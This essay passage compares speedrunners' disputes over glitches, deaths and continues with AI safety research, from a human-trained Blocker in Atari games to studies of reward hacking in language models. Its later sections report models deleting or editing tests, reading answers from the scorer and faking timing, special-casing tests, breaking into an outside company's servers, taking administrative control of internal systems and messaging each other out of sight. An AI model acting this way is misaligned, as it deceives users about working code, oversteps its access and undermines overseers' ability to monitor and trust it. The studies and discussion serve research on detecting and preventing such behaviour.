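At first, the bird rarely died. After 16 million frames, however, it died almost as often as with no oversight. The agent had found another way to die for points. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The bird looked different in that position from the Blocker's training examples, which is probably why the Blocker didn't detect the danger.

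The agent could get around the Blocker without understanding it. It tried actions more or less at random, and whenever the Blocker missed a fatal one, the agent earned extra points and so learned to exploit even a small gap in the safeguard repeatedly.

Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames that they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and trained it again. Deaths fell by a factor of 20:

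| Oversight in *Road Runner* | Deaths per frame | Deaths per million frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| First Blocker | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 100 |

The final Blocker prevented 98% of the deaths, but the aim was to prevent all of them. Blocking worked perfectly in two games with simpler catastrophes. In *Pong*, where the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, the Blocker even stopped an agent that the team had trained to move it there.

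### Why a huge penalty was not enough

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty and no Blocker. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, they made the penalty larger than the total reward an agent could get in a game, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. The agents still never stopped causing catastrophes entirely.

In *Pong*, once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it received no more penalties, and it gradually forgot what they had taught it as it learned other things. Its chance of making the forbidden move varied over time between one in a billion and 30%. When the team stopped all learning and made the agent always choose its preferred move, the attempts stopped completely.

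Penalties can therefore fail even when they are large enough, because the agent can forget them, and in this experiment only another catastrophe reminded it. A Blocker that stays in place avoids this problem because it can stop the forbidden move each time the agent forgets.

The agents in this study were small and learned from nothing but the game, so the exact death rates say little about current AI systems. The cost of supervision may be a more lasting problem. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

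time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For *Pong*, collecting 120 examples of the forbidden move took about four and a half hours of human attention (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). It took so little time only because the untrained agent kept attempting the move. A more careful agent, which attempted it once in 100,000 observations, would have needed about 110 days of human attention to produce as many examples.

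The team estimated that a person would have to watch the agent play *Montezuma's Revenge* for at least a year before it had reached every room with a ledge it could fall from. They suggested letting the overseer take breaks while the agent was somewhere familiar and return when it was about to enter a new room. The system that calls the overseer back would then have to detect every new danger, or block the agent until someone had looked.

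## Glitches and the unwritten rules that players had to write down

The agent in *Road Runner* got around the Blocker by stumbling on a situation that the Blocker had not learned to recognise. Speedrunners find gaps in their rules in a similar way. Someone finishes a run with a trick that nobody had thought to forbid, and the other players have to decide whether it counts. They often argue about this on public forums, and sometimes discover that they had understood the same rules differently.

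### Losing on purpose to get more bombs

In the arcade game *Metal Slug X*, a player who loses a life gets a fresh supply of bombs. After losing the last life, the player can buy a continue with another coin. x2poet made a tool-assisted run in which the character dies often enough to need continues, because this saved time. In the TASVideos thread *New Game Objectives*, a member asked whether the site should recognise this as a new kind of run, and others argued about whether it was acceptable at all.

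One member thought the trouble came from two nearly contradictory goals. A TAS is supposed to show play without human mistakes and to finish faster than any human could. These goals conflict when taking damage or dying saves time, because a planned death can look like sloppy play. The same member reported that most people on the site accepted damage and deaths that saved time and disliked those that didn't.

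moozooh, a senior moderator, objected to continues in particular. Lives are limited, but arcade games offer unlimited continues because their makers wanted to earn more money from weaker players. Someone who needs a continue has already lost, and in moozooh's view nothing achieved afterwards counts. Many arcade games even record this in the score, by raising its last digit each time the player continues. If continues were acceptable, a player could lose at the very start, collect the powerful weapon that some games hand out on continuing, use up all the bombs and then lose again to get more.

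Unlimited continues have a shadow price of zero, because one more makes no difference to a player who can always get another. Using one therefore doesn't reduce the player's reserve. moozooh objected that a player who uses a continue can no longer claim to have beaten the game.

adelikat, who made the *Oregon Trail* run, replied that a TAS represents a player with perfect reflexes and perfect foresight, who would logically have unlimited money too. moozooh answered that the money didn't matter, only the pretence that the game over had never happened. adelikat then pointed to *Rygar*, a game in which the character has a single life. Several published runs die on purpose to skip large parts of it, so all of them show a game over screen, and TASVideos had been publishing runs with game overs since 2004. moozooh had not known this and was disappointed.

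Noxxa, the moderator who judged adelikat's *Oregon Trail* run, defended the use of continues by arguing that a speedrun should take as little time as possible, "disregarding negative side factors" such as damage and game overs. moozooh asked, "Why are we not using cheats again?" Many games contain cheat codes, which are button presses or passwords that the makers built in to give the player extra lives, better weapons or a later starting level.

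Noxxa distinguished two kinds of cheat. Devices that modify the game from outside are unacceptable because a speedrun should complete the game as it is. Codes built into the game are mostly left out for the sake of entertainment, since nobody wants to watch a player skip 90% of a game by typing a password. moozooh found this inconsistent because speed had been the only aim a moment earlier. moozooh also argued that a player who skips 90% of a game with a glitch is pressing buttons to make the game behave in a certain way, just like a player who types a password.

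moozooh was right about the inconsistency. Noxxa's definition left out a condition that Noxxa also believed in, and the question about cheats brought it to light. But this doesn't show that continues are illegitimate, and the *Rygar* runs counted against moozooh's own belief that a speedrun must avoid a game over. Each of them had taken for granted something that the other did not accept.

A member called Bag of Magic Food suggested that the site should have decided on the number of coins allowed per run before it accepted any arcade games. moozooh agreed, and thought it unfair that x2poet was caught up in the dispute. The number of coins matters even more in some other games, such as *Captain America and the Avengers*, where players can buy extra health without dying first. With no limit on coins, a player could ignore damage.

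### Labels for sacrifice and restraint

TASVideos deals with part of this disagreement by labelling runs. A run in which the player dies to save time gets the label "uses death to save time", and one in which the player chooses not to use a time-saving death gets "forgoes time-saving death". The site has a similar pair of labels for damage.

Neither label applies if no death would save time. In the invented level with the spikes, the 33-second route would get the first label, and the 42-second route, with the boots and no death, would get the second. If reappearing took 15 seconds instead of 3, the fastest route with a death would take 45 seconds, so a player who fetched the boots would lose no time by avoiding death. Whoever assigns the label therefore has to know about a faster run the player could have made.

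The glitch labels are less symmetrical. "Heavy glitch abuse" applies to runs that use glitches to save a lot of time or noticeably change how the game looks or plays, and small programming errors don't qualify. "Forgoes time-saving glitches" applies to runs that deliberately avoid glitches that would have helped. Separate pairs of labels cover corrupting the game's memory and skipping major parts of the game.

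TASVideos also has a "pacifist" label for runs that kill as few enemies as possible. The label is not meant for runs where sparing enemies is simply faster, because a player who runs past a guard to save half a second has not shown restraint.

These labels let some players openly sacrifice lives and health and let others refuse to, without everyone having to agree on which is better. However, fast play has become the norm. In a later thread, *New "pausing" movie category?*, a member called Derakon argued that people now expect a TAS to take damage whenever this saves time, so telling them that a player avoided useful damage is more informative than telling them that a player took it. TASVideos still uses both damage labels, but it has dropped an old label for runs that aimed for the fastest speed.

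The site's written rules now also answer moozooh's question about codes. They generally forbid passwords and stage selection, but usually make exceptions for codes that unlock entertaining characters or ways of playing. They also now include the condition that Noxxa had left unstated.

### Three attempts to define a glitch

Players who want to race without glitches have to agree on what a glitch is. Several scholars have tried to help them define the term, mostly using *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* as an example.

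Newman (2019), in *Wrong Warping, Sequence Breaking, and Running through Code*, examined how speedrunners transform the game. Groß and colleagues summarise his three kinds of speedrunning activity:

- **Hidden affordances** are useful possibilities in the mechanics that the designers built, such as walking backwards.
- **Exploiting inconsistencies** means using programming errors, for example to pass through a wall.
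- **Manipulation and reconstruction** means using knowledge of the game's inner workings to connect parts of it that the designers never meant to connect. In one such trick, players add or remove items by exploiting the numbers that the game uses to identify them.

Groß and colleagues count the tricks in the second and third groups as glitches. Under this definition, walking backwards is not a glitch, and players agree. But the designers may have intended Link to step backwards without expecting anyone to cross a field that way, and Newman admits designers' intentions are hard to establish.

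The spike jump in the platform game *Celeste* is harder to classify because it looks the same whether it relies on a design choice or a mistake. Spikes normally kill the character at a touch, but with precise timing a player can jump off them and survive. The jump is a hidden affordance if the designers deliberately made the spikes lenient, but it exploits an inconsistency if they made a mistake in how the game detects contact.

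In *A Practiced Practice*, Scully-Blaker classifies whole runs instead of individual tricks. In a "finesse run", the player acts like an extreme version of the designer's ideal player and uses no game-breaking glitches. The example is a 2011 run of *Super Mario Bros.* that took 4 minutes 58 seconds. In a "deconstructive run", the player uses glitches to break the scripted order of events, perhaps skipping hours of play. The example is a run of *Super Mario 64* in which the player finished in 6 minutes 41 seconds without collecting any stars, although players normally need at least 70 to finish.

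In *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, Ricksand objects that many ordinary tricks fit neither category. An ideal player would not walk backwards for the whole journey, but walking backwards is not a glitch. Groß and colleagues reply that the two categories are the ends of a range, and that an ideal player could be allowed to use hidden affordances. The ideal player could then walk backwards, but would also be much more like a speedrunner. The spike jump has no fixed place in the range, because it could save a fraction of a second in one room and skip an important part of the game in another.

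Ricksand looks for a rule that would permit exploits but not glitches. He borrows the distinction from a YouTuber, EZScape, who defines a glitch as an unintended mechanic with an unintended result, and an exploit as an intended mechanic with an unintended result. Under Ricksand's own test, a glitchless run may use any trick that doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world.

In *Ocarina of Time*, an exploding bomb pushes Link away, so he may use the blast to reach a distant ledge. No law of nature in his world requires him to visit places in a particular order, so he may skip ahead. Cheat codes that make a hero invincible fail the test in most games, because nothing in their stories suggests that he is.

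Walking backwards passes, since nothing in the story prevents it. The spike jump probably fails if touching the spikes is supposed to be deadly, but a player could argue that the character pushes off before the points go in. Ricksand has a similar difficulty with a sword stroke that lengthens Link's jump in mid-air. He suggests the weight of the sword might carry Link forward, but admits this isn't very realistic.

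Groß and colleagues raise two objections to Ricksand's test. What is true in a fictional world depends partly on its audience, so the test may be as arbitrary as the votes that Ricksand wants to replace. The test also misses technical errors that nothing in the game world reveals. One possible example is the power crouch stab in the Japanese version of *Majora's Mask*, the sequel to *Ocarina of Time*. The programmers never gave Link's crouching stab a damage value, so the game reuses the damage of his last attack, but an onlooker sees only a strong stab.

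Ricksand is willing to disqualify most existing glitchless runs to have a consistent principle. He objects to votes because the same run can be a world record one year and invalid another. Groß and colleagues answer that speedrunning is inherently arbitrary. Players who want to compare times do not need a definition that works for every game, as long as they all follow the same list.

### Means and ends in *Ocarina of Time*

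When ZeldaSpeedRuns, a website for players of Zelda games, added a glitchless category for *Ocarina of Time*, its organisers admitted in *all dungeons and glitchless added to ocarina of time leaderboards* that a solid set of rules was "incredibly difficult" to devise. They adopted a set that Japanese players had been using for some time.

ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Ocarina of Time* page preserves an older list, alongside runs dating from 2013 to 2018. By 2023 players had two glitchless categories. SwordlessLink (2023), in *Submission #8036*, made a TAS for the any% version, in which players may skip whatever they can. SwordlessLink (2023), in *Submission #8267*, followed the stricter rules of "all main quests". This is how the three lists treat some of the same tricks:

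| Trick | Older list | Any% (2023) | All main quests (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage boost | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Death warp | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dying for another advantage | Several uses banned | Banned | Banned |
| Leaving the boundaries of the map | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Skipping an owl's speech by switching weapons | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Opening underwater chests in iron boots | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

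The older list banned certain results as well as certain techniques. Players could not rescue the carpenters by any method while Link was still a child. The 2023 any% rules ban only techniques, on the principle "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends." SwordlessLink could skip a long climb by walking along the edge of the map to the top of a mountain, because every move that got Link there was permitted.

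The rules for "all main quests" are meant to produce a run that feels glitchless. They ban leaving the map and skipping cutscenes, and they require players to complete all eight main dungeons. SwordlessLink's any% run takes about 2 hours 4 minutes and the "all main quests" run about 3 hours 27 minutes, though much of the difference comes from the extra quests.

Players can still take risks under strict rules. In the stricter category, SwordlessLink collects two extra heart containers, which increase Link's health. One would have been enough to survive the heat of the Fire Temple, but the second lets Link take a shortcut across lava and still reach the next boss alive. Under both sets of rules, players can trade health for time, but they can die on purpose only for a death warp.

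The lists also have to cover tricks that nobody has discovered yet. The older list included the warning "If something questionable is not explicitly listed as allowed, it's probably banned," so a runner with a new trick needed to ask first. The OoT Randomizer Wiki, which serves players of a version of the game with its items shuffled, has the opposite policy in one of its rule sets. Players may assume that an unlisted technique is allowed unless it breaks one of the stated bans, so anyone who dislikes a new trick has to get the rules changed.

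Even a rule about "questionable" tricks depends on what players find questionable. SwordlessLink walks backwards as much as possible, but none of the three lists mentions the trick, evidently because players saw no need to give permission for it.

*Submission #9546* (Eumeus14, 2025) is a tool-assisted speedrun of *Majora's Mask* made under glitchless rules that try to name every banned technique. An earlier list on ZeldaSpeedRuns had included a warning about questionable tricks. The newer rules allow Link to walk backwards everywhere except past one guard in the east of Clock Town, presumably because the guard is supposed to stop him.

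Naming every technique can also make a ban too broad. The rules forbid a trick called a Z-slide, but Eumeus14 points out that a Z-slide technically happens every time a player presses or releases the Z button. Read literally, the ban would disqualify practically everyone. Eumeus14 took the rule to mean that players must not repeat the slide several times in a row to keep their speed, and explained this interpretation when submitting the run.

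Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, concludes that "glitchless" means excluding only some glitches, usually to preserve parts of a game that players enjoy. A glitch in *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* cut the any% record from about 53 minutes to 12. Players kept the new record and created another category that excludes the glitch. When Hemmingsen wrote, the record for *Morrowind*, a role-playing game with nearly 450 quests, was under five minutes even without "major glitches".

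### Exploiting a game and cheating other players

Hemmingsen defends glitches that look like cheating to people outside the hobby, such as walking through a wall. Speedrunners treat a game's code as its physics, Hemmingsen argues, so a glitch is like the Fosbury Flop, the backwards jump that transformed the high jump. Dick Fosbury used the laws of nature in a way nobody had expected, and other jumpers copied him. Scully-Blaker similarly argues that players cannot break the rules in the code, because the code allows anything they manage to do in an unmodified game.

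Communities still forbid a good deal. Hemmingsen sorts the forbidden practices into four groups:

1. Changing the hardware, for example with a controller that presses a button rapidly by itself.
2. Changing the game's code.
3. Deceiving the judges, for example by splicing pieces of several attempts into one video and presenting it as a single run.
4. Using cheat codes.

Using a game's code can be hard to distinguish from changing it. In *Ocarina of Time*, players can make the game read its instructions from the wrong part of its memory, including the name they typed in at the start. One leading player told Digital Trends that this lets them run practically any code they like from inside the game, and any% runners use it to finish very quickly. Making the same changes to the memory with outside software would be cheating.

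Any% runners, however, make those changes with a controller, in an unmodified copy of the game. That restriction is part of the challenge they agreed to. In another of Hemmingsen's examples from the same game, players lift one side of the cartridge to make Link glitch in a useful way. This requires no outside software, but communities generally forbid it because the player is interfering with the console instead of playing the game.

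Cheat codes are harder to explain this way, since the makers put them in the game and players enter them with the controller. In *Grand Theft Auto IV*, players may not dial the secret telephone number that restores their health, but in *Ocarina of Time* they may use a glitch that makes Link practically invincible, except in the glitchless categories. Hemmingsen explains the difference by saying that speedrunners value subverting the designers' intentions. A glitch lets them avoid a challenge the designers wanted them to face, whereas the designers intended a cheat code to make the game easier.

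But speedrunners also use shortcuts that designers intended, such as the warp zones in *Super Mario Bros.* Ricksand tries to exclude cheat codes because entering one takes no skill, but players also need no skill to kill every enemy on the screen with holy water in *Devil May Cry*. It may be simpler to accept Noxxa's explanation that players agreed to leave codes out because they would usually make runs dull.

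Ricksand borrows a definition of cheating from the philosophy of sport. A cheat breaks an appropriate interpretation of the shared rules to gain an advantage, and tries to avoid detection. A player who commits a strategic foul also breaks a rule, but expects and accepts the penalty. Ricksand compares a death warp to a strategic foul, because the player lets the game register the death and send Link back.

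He contrasts this with a trick in *The Wind Waker*, a later *Zelda* game, in which Link's health reaches zero but he picks up a heart before the game registers his death. Ricksand calls this cheating because the player keeps the game from detecting the death. The comparison is imperfect because a game has no stake in the result and cannot be wronged. Only the other runners and the moderators could be cheated, and they can see Link pick up the heart in the video.

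Whether a run is honest can depend on disclosure. A TAS, for example, is fraudulent when someone passes it off as live play. Splicing is likewise dishonest because viewers think they are watching one continuous attempt.

Being open about a method does not always make a run valid, though. A runner who admits to using a controller with automatic rapid fire has deceived nobody, but still does not belong in rankings where everyone else presses the buttons themselves, because the other runners never agreed to compete on those terms. They could open a separate category for such controllers, where the same run would be valid.

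The wording of a rule matters because players can learn from it in advance what the others have agreed to, but it can be wrong or incomplete. Eumeus14 technically broke the ban on Z-slides but told everyone how and why, which is hardly cheating. x2poet used continues before TASVideos had decided whether to allow them, in a run that anyone could watch. If the site had then banned continues, x2poet might have had to make a slower run, but would not have deceived anyone.

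Hiding a trick that exploits a gap in the rules is different from using it openly, even if no written rule forbids the trick, because other players can't object to something they don't know about. Video makes such tricks harder to hide. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Leaderboard Rules* make video optional, but advise anyone whose time is close to the record to provide it and warn that moderators may delete suspicious times.

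## Language models that take forbidden shortcuts, and what permission changes

A speedrunner who uses a disputed trick on video lets other players judge it, but people who give work to a language model may see only a message that the job is done. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose coding assistant ran into failing tests and "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the fault.

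The assistant was working as an agent, which means it could repeatedly edit files, run commands and see the results until it stopped. An agent like this works among safety margins, comparable to a health bar in a game, that somebody put there for a reason.

### What an agent can use up

A software test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and checks the result. Suppose a project has ten tests, the agent's code passes nine, and the score is the share of tests that pass. Fixing the bug might take an hour, while deleting the failing test takes a second and raises the score from 90% to 100% but leaves the bug in place for the program's users.

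Tests are one of several reserves that an agent can give up:

| Reserve | Nearest thing in a video game | Whom or what it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The health display, which shows trouble before it is fatal | People who will rely on the program |
| Backups | A checkpoint | Work that a wrong command would destroy |
| Confirmation steps | None | Users whose instructions the agent has misread |
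| Limits on access | The walls of a level | Everything outside the task |
| Other people's property | None | People who never agreed to take part |

Scores often leave out safety margins because grading covers only the task and happens when it ends. A backup that nobody has needed by then adds nothing to the score, just as health is no use to a speedrunner after the last enemy, but the user still needs the files the next day.

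Speedrunners also risk only their own runs. An agent that deletes a backup or breaks into a server uses up someone else's safety margin, often against an explicit instruction. When there is such an instruction, the argument for using up a margin fails, because its last premise is that no binding rule forbids it. The agent is then more like a runner who cheats than one who takes damage to save time.

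### Taking the answer from the scorer

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides an early set of measurements. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, was testing them on tasks in software and AI research. Most of the examples involve OpenAI's o3 model.

In one task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. The scoring program worked out the correct answer, ran o3's code, and checked its answer and speed. o3's code searched the running scoring program for the answer and returned that without doing the calculation. It also switched off the step that made the timer wait for the chip, so it seemed correct and almost infinitely fast. o3 wrote in a comment that the code would do the real calculation when run anywhere else.

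METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually tried it in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests the rate was higher because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software to connect the model to them.

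The true rates may be considerably higher. METR looked for hacks by examining suspiciously high scores and by having another model review the runs. It compared these methods on one set of runs from a different model. Both methods found the same two hacks, the reviewing model found two more, and the score checks found one more.

METR also tried telling o3 to behave. It added one of four instructions to the prompt for a single programming task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results:

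| Added to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to hack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The difference between 70% and 80% is only two runs, so the table can't show which instruction worked best. None of the instructions came close to stopping the hacks.

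People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who hacked a task the way the models did. METR adds that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally did so.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

A hack can be hard to tell from a clever solution, so Zhong and colleagues designed tasks that a model can pass only by hacking. They took programming problems from two existing collections, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one problem, the correct function returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. In the prompt, they tell the model to follow the instructions rather than the tests, so an honest model should score zero.

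GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong. It passed only 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks, which are shorter and usually involve a single file.

Other tasks contained tests that contradicted each other. One test might require a function to return 4 for an input of 2, while another required 5 for the same input. Some models passed by writing a function that counted how many times the tests had called it and changed its answer to match. Others returned an object coded to compare as equal to anything. Claude models mostly edited the tests, although the prompt forbade this.

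The wording of the prompt mattered much more here than it had in METR's experiment. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt told them only to write the function and leave the tests alone. Cheating fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3 under a stricter prompt, which instructed them to stop if they found a faulty test and explain what was wrong with it.

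The strict prompt worked less well on the harder SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time, compared with 66% under a looser prompt. Zhong and colleagues then let the models end a task immediately by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

METR's instructions told o3 what not to do, while the more successful instructions in ImpossibleBench also told the model what to do instead if it got stuck. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, but the comparison is rough because METR's task had an honest solution and the ImpossibleBench tasks did not.

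Limiting access to the tests also helped. Hiding them cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Giving the models read-only access restored their performance on those versions and stopped them from editing the tests. However, they still wrote functions to recognise a particular test.

Allowing several attempts raised the average pass rate across all the models from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, but it also raised the average cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

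### Shortcuts, carelessness and mistakes

An agent that breaks a rule may have misunderstood it, forgotten it or ignored it. One task allowed only a few types of operation, and models often used others. METR left this task out of its count because it could not tell whether the models were exploiting a weak scorer or had lost track of the instructions.

The code for the graphics chip is easier to judge because it checked whether the scorer was running it and behaved differently if so, which is hard to do by accident. METR also showed o3 its plan and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

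An answer given afterwards is weaker evidence than the code, because a model may notice a problem only when asked about it. Reasoning written before the action would be better evidence, but it is often missing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for such reasoning in tests of hacking skill, in which a model has to find hidden text in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside the test's scope or rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

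Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. When AISI asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning, but in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Some attempted shortcuts are also mistakes. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often assumed that the answers to a programming contest were stored somewhere it could reach and wrote code to read them, but there were no stored answers. METR counted this as reward hacking because o3 had probably learned the habit from hacks that worked in training. Like Claude's blackout in *Pokémon Red*, it was a poor way to reach the goal, so it isn't evidence of skilful optimisation.

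Agents can also be careless without trying to fool anyone. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which covers its safety tests, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the earlier Mythos Preview's system card, lists examples such as making sweeping changes when a small fix would do, and putting made-up data into what looked like a live system. This might harm a user as much as cheating would, but the remedy could be different. A clearer warning may help an agent that has misunderstood the situation, but METR's warnings did little to stop o3 from cheating.

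### Outside the test

Researchers design tests like ImpossibleBench to provoke cheating, so cheating rates on these tests are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports a set of problems, including disabled checks, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

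A low rate of problems per completion can still affect many users, because one coding session may involve many completions. If a session has 100 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of going wrong, about 1% of sessions will contain a problem. Rogero cites a study by the research lab Transluce that searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found a flagrant or highly consequential case in nearly 2% of the sessions. The two figures cover different models and different kinds of behaviour, so they need not conflict.

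The most serious cases have involved other people's property. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test materials, apparently to find a way to cheat. For more than two months before that, according to Rogero, models had exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It repaired the faults and continued training, and within days the models found another way to communicate. The agent in *Road Runner* also found a way around its safeguard, but it couldn't do any damage outside the game.

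More capable models do not always cheat more. Rogero describes three studies with conflicting results. In one, stronger models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. In ImpossibleBench, the exception was Claude models, and in the third study, stronger models cheated less. AISI found no clear trend and thinks the details of a model's training matter more than its capability.

### How a cheating habit forms and spreads

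In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how models acquire the habit, using an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine some numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with a program that checks the answer, and it can change both. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target to something easier, or making the checker accept anything. A separate check, hidden from the model, records whether it really solved the puzzle.

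Only two of the eight models tested learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The team then gave models about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, contained cheating. After that preparation, several models that had learned to solve the puzzles honestly learned to cheat instead. One of them cheated on 96% of the puzzles by the end. But another model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly ever cheated even after seeing the examples.

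For EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. They had more trouble than expected getting models to learn to hack through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily when the researchers trained them on examples.

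The habit can also spread beyond programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In the original experiment, models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar result from the kind of training it uses for its products. According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

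### Asking for the hack during training

One of Anthropic's remedies was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that an exploit is allowed, or even ask for it, and then leave that instruction out when people use the model. They hope the model will learn to hack only when asked, rather than whenever it can.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small language model. They trained it on programming problems whose solutions all cheated. Each problem came with one test, and the solution just returned the answer needed to pass that test. For some copies of the model, they added an instruction to each training prompt to write code that would pass the given test and fail on other inputs.

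Wichers and colleagues then gave all the copies new problems without that instruction. The copies trained with the instruction cheated less and solved more problems correctly than those trained without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems than before training, although it had never seen an honest solution. The researchers think it had still learned from the examples how to follow instructions and write valid code.

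Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) show the effect more visibly in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, which would normally teach it both habits. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

Their explanation is that the instruction already makes the behaviour more likely, so training changes the model less. In this kind of training, the pressure to change depends on how unlikely the example answer was, usually measured as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. If a model gives a cheating solution a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt and 50% under a prompt that asks for cheating, the measure is 4.6 under the ordinary prompt and only 0.7 under the other, so much less remains for the model to learn.

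Some of Wichers and colleagues' results support this explanation. In four of their five comparisons, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the explanation is incomplete at best, because in the programming experiment above the instructions worked even though none of them made the untrained model cheat.

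The instruction also has to describe the relevant behavior. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing code in C#, worked much worse. Small changes in wording could matter too. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

Giving a model an instruction during training can keep a habit from spreading without removing the habit itself. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, reward hacking and unusual artistic tastes, each time with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This greatly reduced bad behaviour on unrelated questions, but the models kept the narrow habit they had learned, even without the instruction. This may be because the instruction described malice in general rather than that habit. Wichers and colleagues reduced the hacking itself by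 asking for the specific hack.

Wichers and colleagues' work has two limits, according to Anthropic's summary: developers have to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance, and the experiments used only training on example answers. Khalifa and colleagues tried giving a model permission to cheat during reinforcement learning. The model cheated nearly all the time when the prompt included the permission, but almost stopped after they removed it.

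### Permission as a trigger

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that prompts other than those giving permission can also set off hacking. Such a model would probably be harder to manage than one that hacks only when someone allows it.

One experiment used answers to 90 questions that matched the life of Adolf Hitler without naming him, such as Wagner for a favourite composer, mixed with many harmless answers. After ordinary training on this mix, a model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the training examples. Other copies were trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." When tested without that instruction, most of them hardly ever gave the name.

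When Dubiński and colleagues put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. When they gave the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters," the rate was still substantial, though it varied greatly between copies. A different training instruction worked better. It suppressed the behaviour in every copy, and only very similar wording brought it back.

The same problem appeared in models trained on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction. Some later gave harmful answers when a prompt described them as honest or truth-seeking. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did this.

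The method seems to leave less harmful behavior behind when a model trains on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When later given the exact same instruction with other questions, copies trained on GPT-4.1's own wrong answers gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for copies trained on another model's. The copies trained on GPT-4.1's own answers gave no harmful answers when the instruction had similar wording or the opposite meaning. In a related experiment, including written reasoning in the training examples also helped.

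Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation may be worth using, since it often removes bad behaviour from ordinary conversation. But a developer who tests only ordinary conversation could miss the bad behaviour that remains.

### Permission in a speedrun and in training

Permission also changes how people interpret a glitch in a speedrun. The any% category allows runners to walk through walls, so nobody takes this as a sign that a runner who does it will cheat in a glitchless race. Inoculation prompting seems to separate a permitted act from a general habit of cheating in a similar way.

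The comparison fails partly because a runner can read the rules of both categories and knows which one applies, while a model may associate the behaviour with features of the training prompt, including its wording. Dubiński and colleagues' model that showed the behaviour when given the opposite instruction was like a runner who starts using glitches after hearing the words "no glitches".

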